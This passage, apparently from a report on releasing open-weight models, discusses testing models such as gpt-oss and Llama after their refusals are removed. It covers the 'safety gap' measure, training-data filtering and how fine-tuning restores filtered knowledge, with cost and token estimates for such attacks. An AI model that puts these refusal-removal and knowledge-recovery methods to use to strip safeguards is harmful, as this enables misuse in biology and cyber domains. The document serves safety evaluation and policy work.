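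Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which people could already download. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four in biology, though often by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests it scored about three to five points higher than the DeepSeek model with a web browser. When no model could browse, another public model did about as well as the original gpt-oss on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological ability available to the public but would not advance it much.

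Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, gpt-oss. The other three models in the comparison might also have improved with the same fine-tuning, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. This strengthens the case for releasing gpt-oss, but it also means the study did not measure how dangerous the public models of 2025 could become.

### Whether other developers have done the same

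There is little sign that other developers have followed OpenAI's example. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what some of them had published. Meta had reported testing its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not its methods or results. Alibaba had published a brief safety evaluation of Qwen 2.5. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues knew, neither company had removed the safeguards before testing. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of R1.

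In July 2026, Hadley still knew of no published example from a major release. That month, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) described "robust safety testing" as part of the company's approach to releasing models such as Inkling. That phrase could cover tests with or without the safeguards.

Z.AI and the social enterprise Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues in November 2026. Z.AI helped write it, so the company has endorsed, in principle, testing after fine-tuning. It is unclear from the framework whether the security partners who evaluated GLM-5.3 before its release fine-tuned the model.

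Outsiders can do some of the missing verification once a model is public. If a model hardly ever refuses, as was the case with GLM-5.2 in offensive cyber tests, an ordinary test already measures much of what a copy with its refusals removed could do, though not what further training might add.

### Dangerous ability grows with model size

Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI wrote free software that removes a model's safeguards and tests the model before and after. They tried it on Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

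They measured willingness and knowledge separately. For biology, they measured willingness with 283 questions about biological weapons, counting how often the model complied. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called WMDP, which covers harmless material related to weapons. They then multiplied the two:

effective dangerous capability = share of requests answered × share of knowledge questions answered correctly

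The Llama models' knowledge scores rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed the scores. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, but versions without the safeguards complied with up to 95%.

Suppose a small model and a large one, with knowledge scores of 55% and 85%, each comply with 4% of requests. Multiplying knowledge by compliance gives scores of 0.02 and 0.03, so the models look almost equally safe. If someone removes their refusals and both then comply with 95% of requests, the scores rise to 0.52 and 0.81, revealing the difference in knowledge that the refusals had hidden. Dombrowski and colleagues call the increase after removal the safety gap, and found that it widened with model size in both model families.

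The multiplication is a rough substitute for asking dangerous questions and having experts check the answers. A model might know the harmless material but be unable to give working instructions. Multiple-choice scores also overstate what weak models know. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions, not far below the smallest Llama model's score. The rise from 55% to 85% is still good evidence that larger models know more.

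Fine-tuning models to remove their refusals lowered the quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions by about 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Removing refusals by editing the weights, without further training, caused almost no loss. A tester who used only the fine-tuned versions could therefore underestimate what a model can do once its refusals are removed.

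Good refusal scores on smaller models give a developer little reassurance about a planned larger one. Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate the safety gap before training, when they can still change the model's size or training data.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before a model trains on them. It is meant to lower the model's maximum capability in that subject, so that the model can give less help with it even after someone removes the refusals.

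O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their filter searches every document for words linked to biological threats and sends any document with at least two such words to a small AI model, which judges whether the content is dangerous. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the main model. The strictest version skipped the second check and removed every document the word search had caught, about 8% to 9% of the total.

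The filtered models performed much worse than the unfiltered model on the dangerous topics but about as well on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning each model for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this substantially better than any alternative tested.

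O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering improved on defences added after training by more than tenfold. They compared it with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics. They left out TAR, a tamper-resistant training method, because it needs a lot of computation and had proved unreliable in earlier tests. Filtering also survived ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking.

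The attack took 17 hours on two high-end chips. At $3.60 per chip-hour, the rate the former trader paid to work on Kimi K2.5, it would cost about $120. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning could easily run thousands more.

They think the data may be a bigger obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material might be harder to collect than harmless substitutes. But only one person has to collect it, because anyone who successfully retrains a filtered model can publish the result, just as someone who removes refusals can.

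A filtered model can also use dangerous information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find a passage with a search tool, a person can usually find it too, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for a simple fact than for a long project, where a user may need help understanding and combining many papers.

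Filtering training data works less well for behaviour than for knowledge. Leaving out virology papers may keep a model ignorant of virology, but a model doesn't need specialist facts to be abusive or to attempt a harmful request, such as writing a phishing email. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why earlier projects that filtered out toxic text did not reliably produce models that resisted misuse.

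### The filtering that did not help gpt-oss

OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biological content out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see whether the halving had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. After they removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data seemed to have had no substantial effect.

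Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering may depend heavily on how a developer does it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on the dangerous topics, whereas OpenAI tested the effect of having half as much biology data. A model trained on half the data may still learn most of the subject. OpenAI's result is therefore weak evidence against thorough filtering, but good evidence that a verifier should not accept "we filtered the data" as proof of a low ceiling.

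The AI company Scale and several partners studied biological models such as Evo 2, which learn from DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They found that knowledge of dangerous pathogens could persist in a model despite filtering, and that common techniques could recover it.

More precise filtering may help. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 when they filtered whole documents.

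How hard it is to restore the missing knowledge depends on the test. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as the filtered topic, and fine-tuned filtered models until they predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For a model with a billion weights, this took only about 100,000 tokens, roughly a three-thousandth of the number O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. The two results are compatible because a model can learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it can answer questions about their contents.

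Glarou and Jaggi added another defence by following every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. With this method, the billion-weight model needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so the method may suit larger ones. But 2.1 million tokens is less than 1% of the text in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, and the computation would cost very little.

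### Why a shelf life makes sense for a capability ceiling

If testers remove a model's safeguards, train it intensively and find that it still cannot do something dangerous, publishing the weights does not make that finding false. At first, outsiders have the same weights and roughly the same methods as the testers. The finding becomes less reliable as those methods improve.

Suppose a score of 60 on some test marks the point of danger, and the best fine-tuned version of a model scores 45. If better methods raise the score people can get from the same weights by 1.5 points a month, then

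shelf life = (danger score − tested ceiling) / monthly improvement = (60 − 45) / 1.5 = 10 months

At 5 points a month, it would be 3 months. These numbers are invented, and the rate of improvement is hard to estimate. Anthropic's former six-month interval between assessments was a similar guess.

In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues used simple software to connect the model to its tools. They note that other researchers got better results by dividing a task among several helper programs. Software that does this might make up for some of the poor time management and clumsy tool use that held gpt-oss back in cybersecurity.

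Cheaper computation can raise the ceiling without any new method, because the same budget buys more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional cyber exercises. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but not for someone trying to attack a live system unnoticed.

Better data could also help an attacker, particularly with a filtered model. Other AI systems reduce the need for expertise. The post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that when an AI agent can do the engineering needed to bypass a safeguard, cost is the main remaining barrier.

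Re-testing is more useful here than it is for refusals. If a verifier applies this year's best fine-tuning methods to its own snapshot, it learns what anyone else could now do with the same weights, without having to track down other copies. Release makes this easier because independent researchers can run the tests without the developer's permission.

A developer cannot recall a released model after a bad test result. Tse and colleagues write that if a released model proves unacceptably dangerous, the response has to come from the rest of society. For a biological risk, this might mean stricter checks by companies that make DNA to order. The UK AI Security Institute says that removing the download can still slow a model's spread, and that offering a safer replacement may lead people to stop using the original. A verifier can therefore use a shelf life to decide when to test again, and a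 developer should leave enough margin at release for others to prepare if the next test goes badly.

### No test proves the worst case

A test after removal can show that a model is dangerous, but it can't rule out that someone will later make it dangerous. Strictly speaking, such tests give only a lower bound on what attackers could extract, as O'Brien and colleagues say, not the tighter upper bounds that Tse and colleagues describe. If testers reach a score of 45, the true ceiling is at least 45, and a better attack might reach 70.

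Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they may have fallen short. Their training data was limited and included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws, and they did not try further pre-training on the material that OpenAI had filtered out. The lack of further pre-training matters for any model whose safety depends on missing knowledge, because restoring that knowledge is the obvious thing for an attacker to try.

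The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how hard the testers tried. If a team with a million dollars and OpenAI's training methods fails in an attack, that is good evidence that a small criminal group would fail in the same year. It is much weaker evidence that a government laboratory would fail, or that the small group would still fail three years later. A verifier can make its finding more useful by stating the budget, tools and methods the testers used, so that others can judge when these are outdated.

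### Comparisons with other public models date quickly

The claim that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download compared it with the public models of August 2025. Moonshot alone has since released Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3. An older model adds less risk as better ones appear, so the claim probably still holds for gpt-oss. But the comparison becomes a worse guide to new releases, because the models already available keep improving.

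Suppose each new model is 5% more capable in a dangerous field than the best public one. Every developer can truthfully claim that its release adds little, yet after 15 such releases the best public model is about twice as capable as at the start. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as added risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release. A fixed danger threshold would account for the trend, since the fifteenth model would have to meet the same standard as the first.
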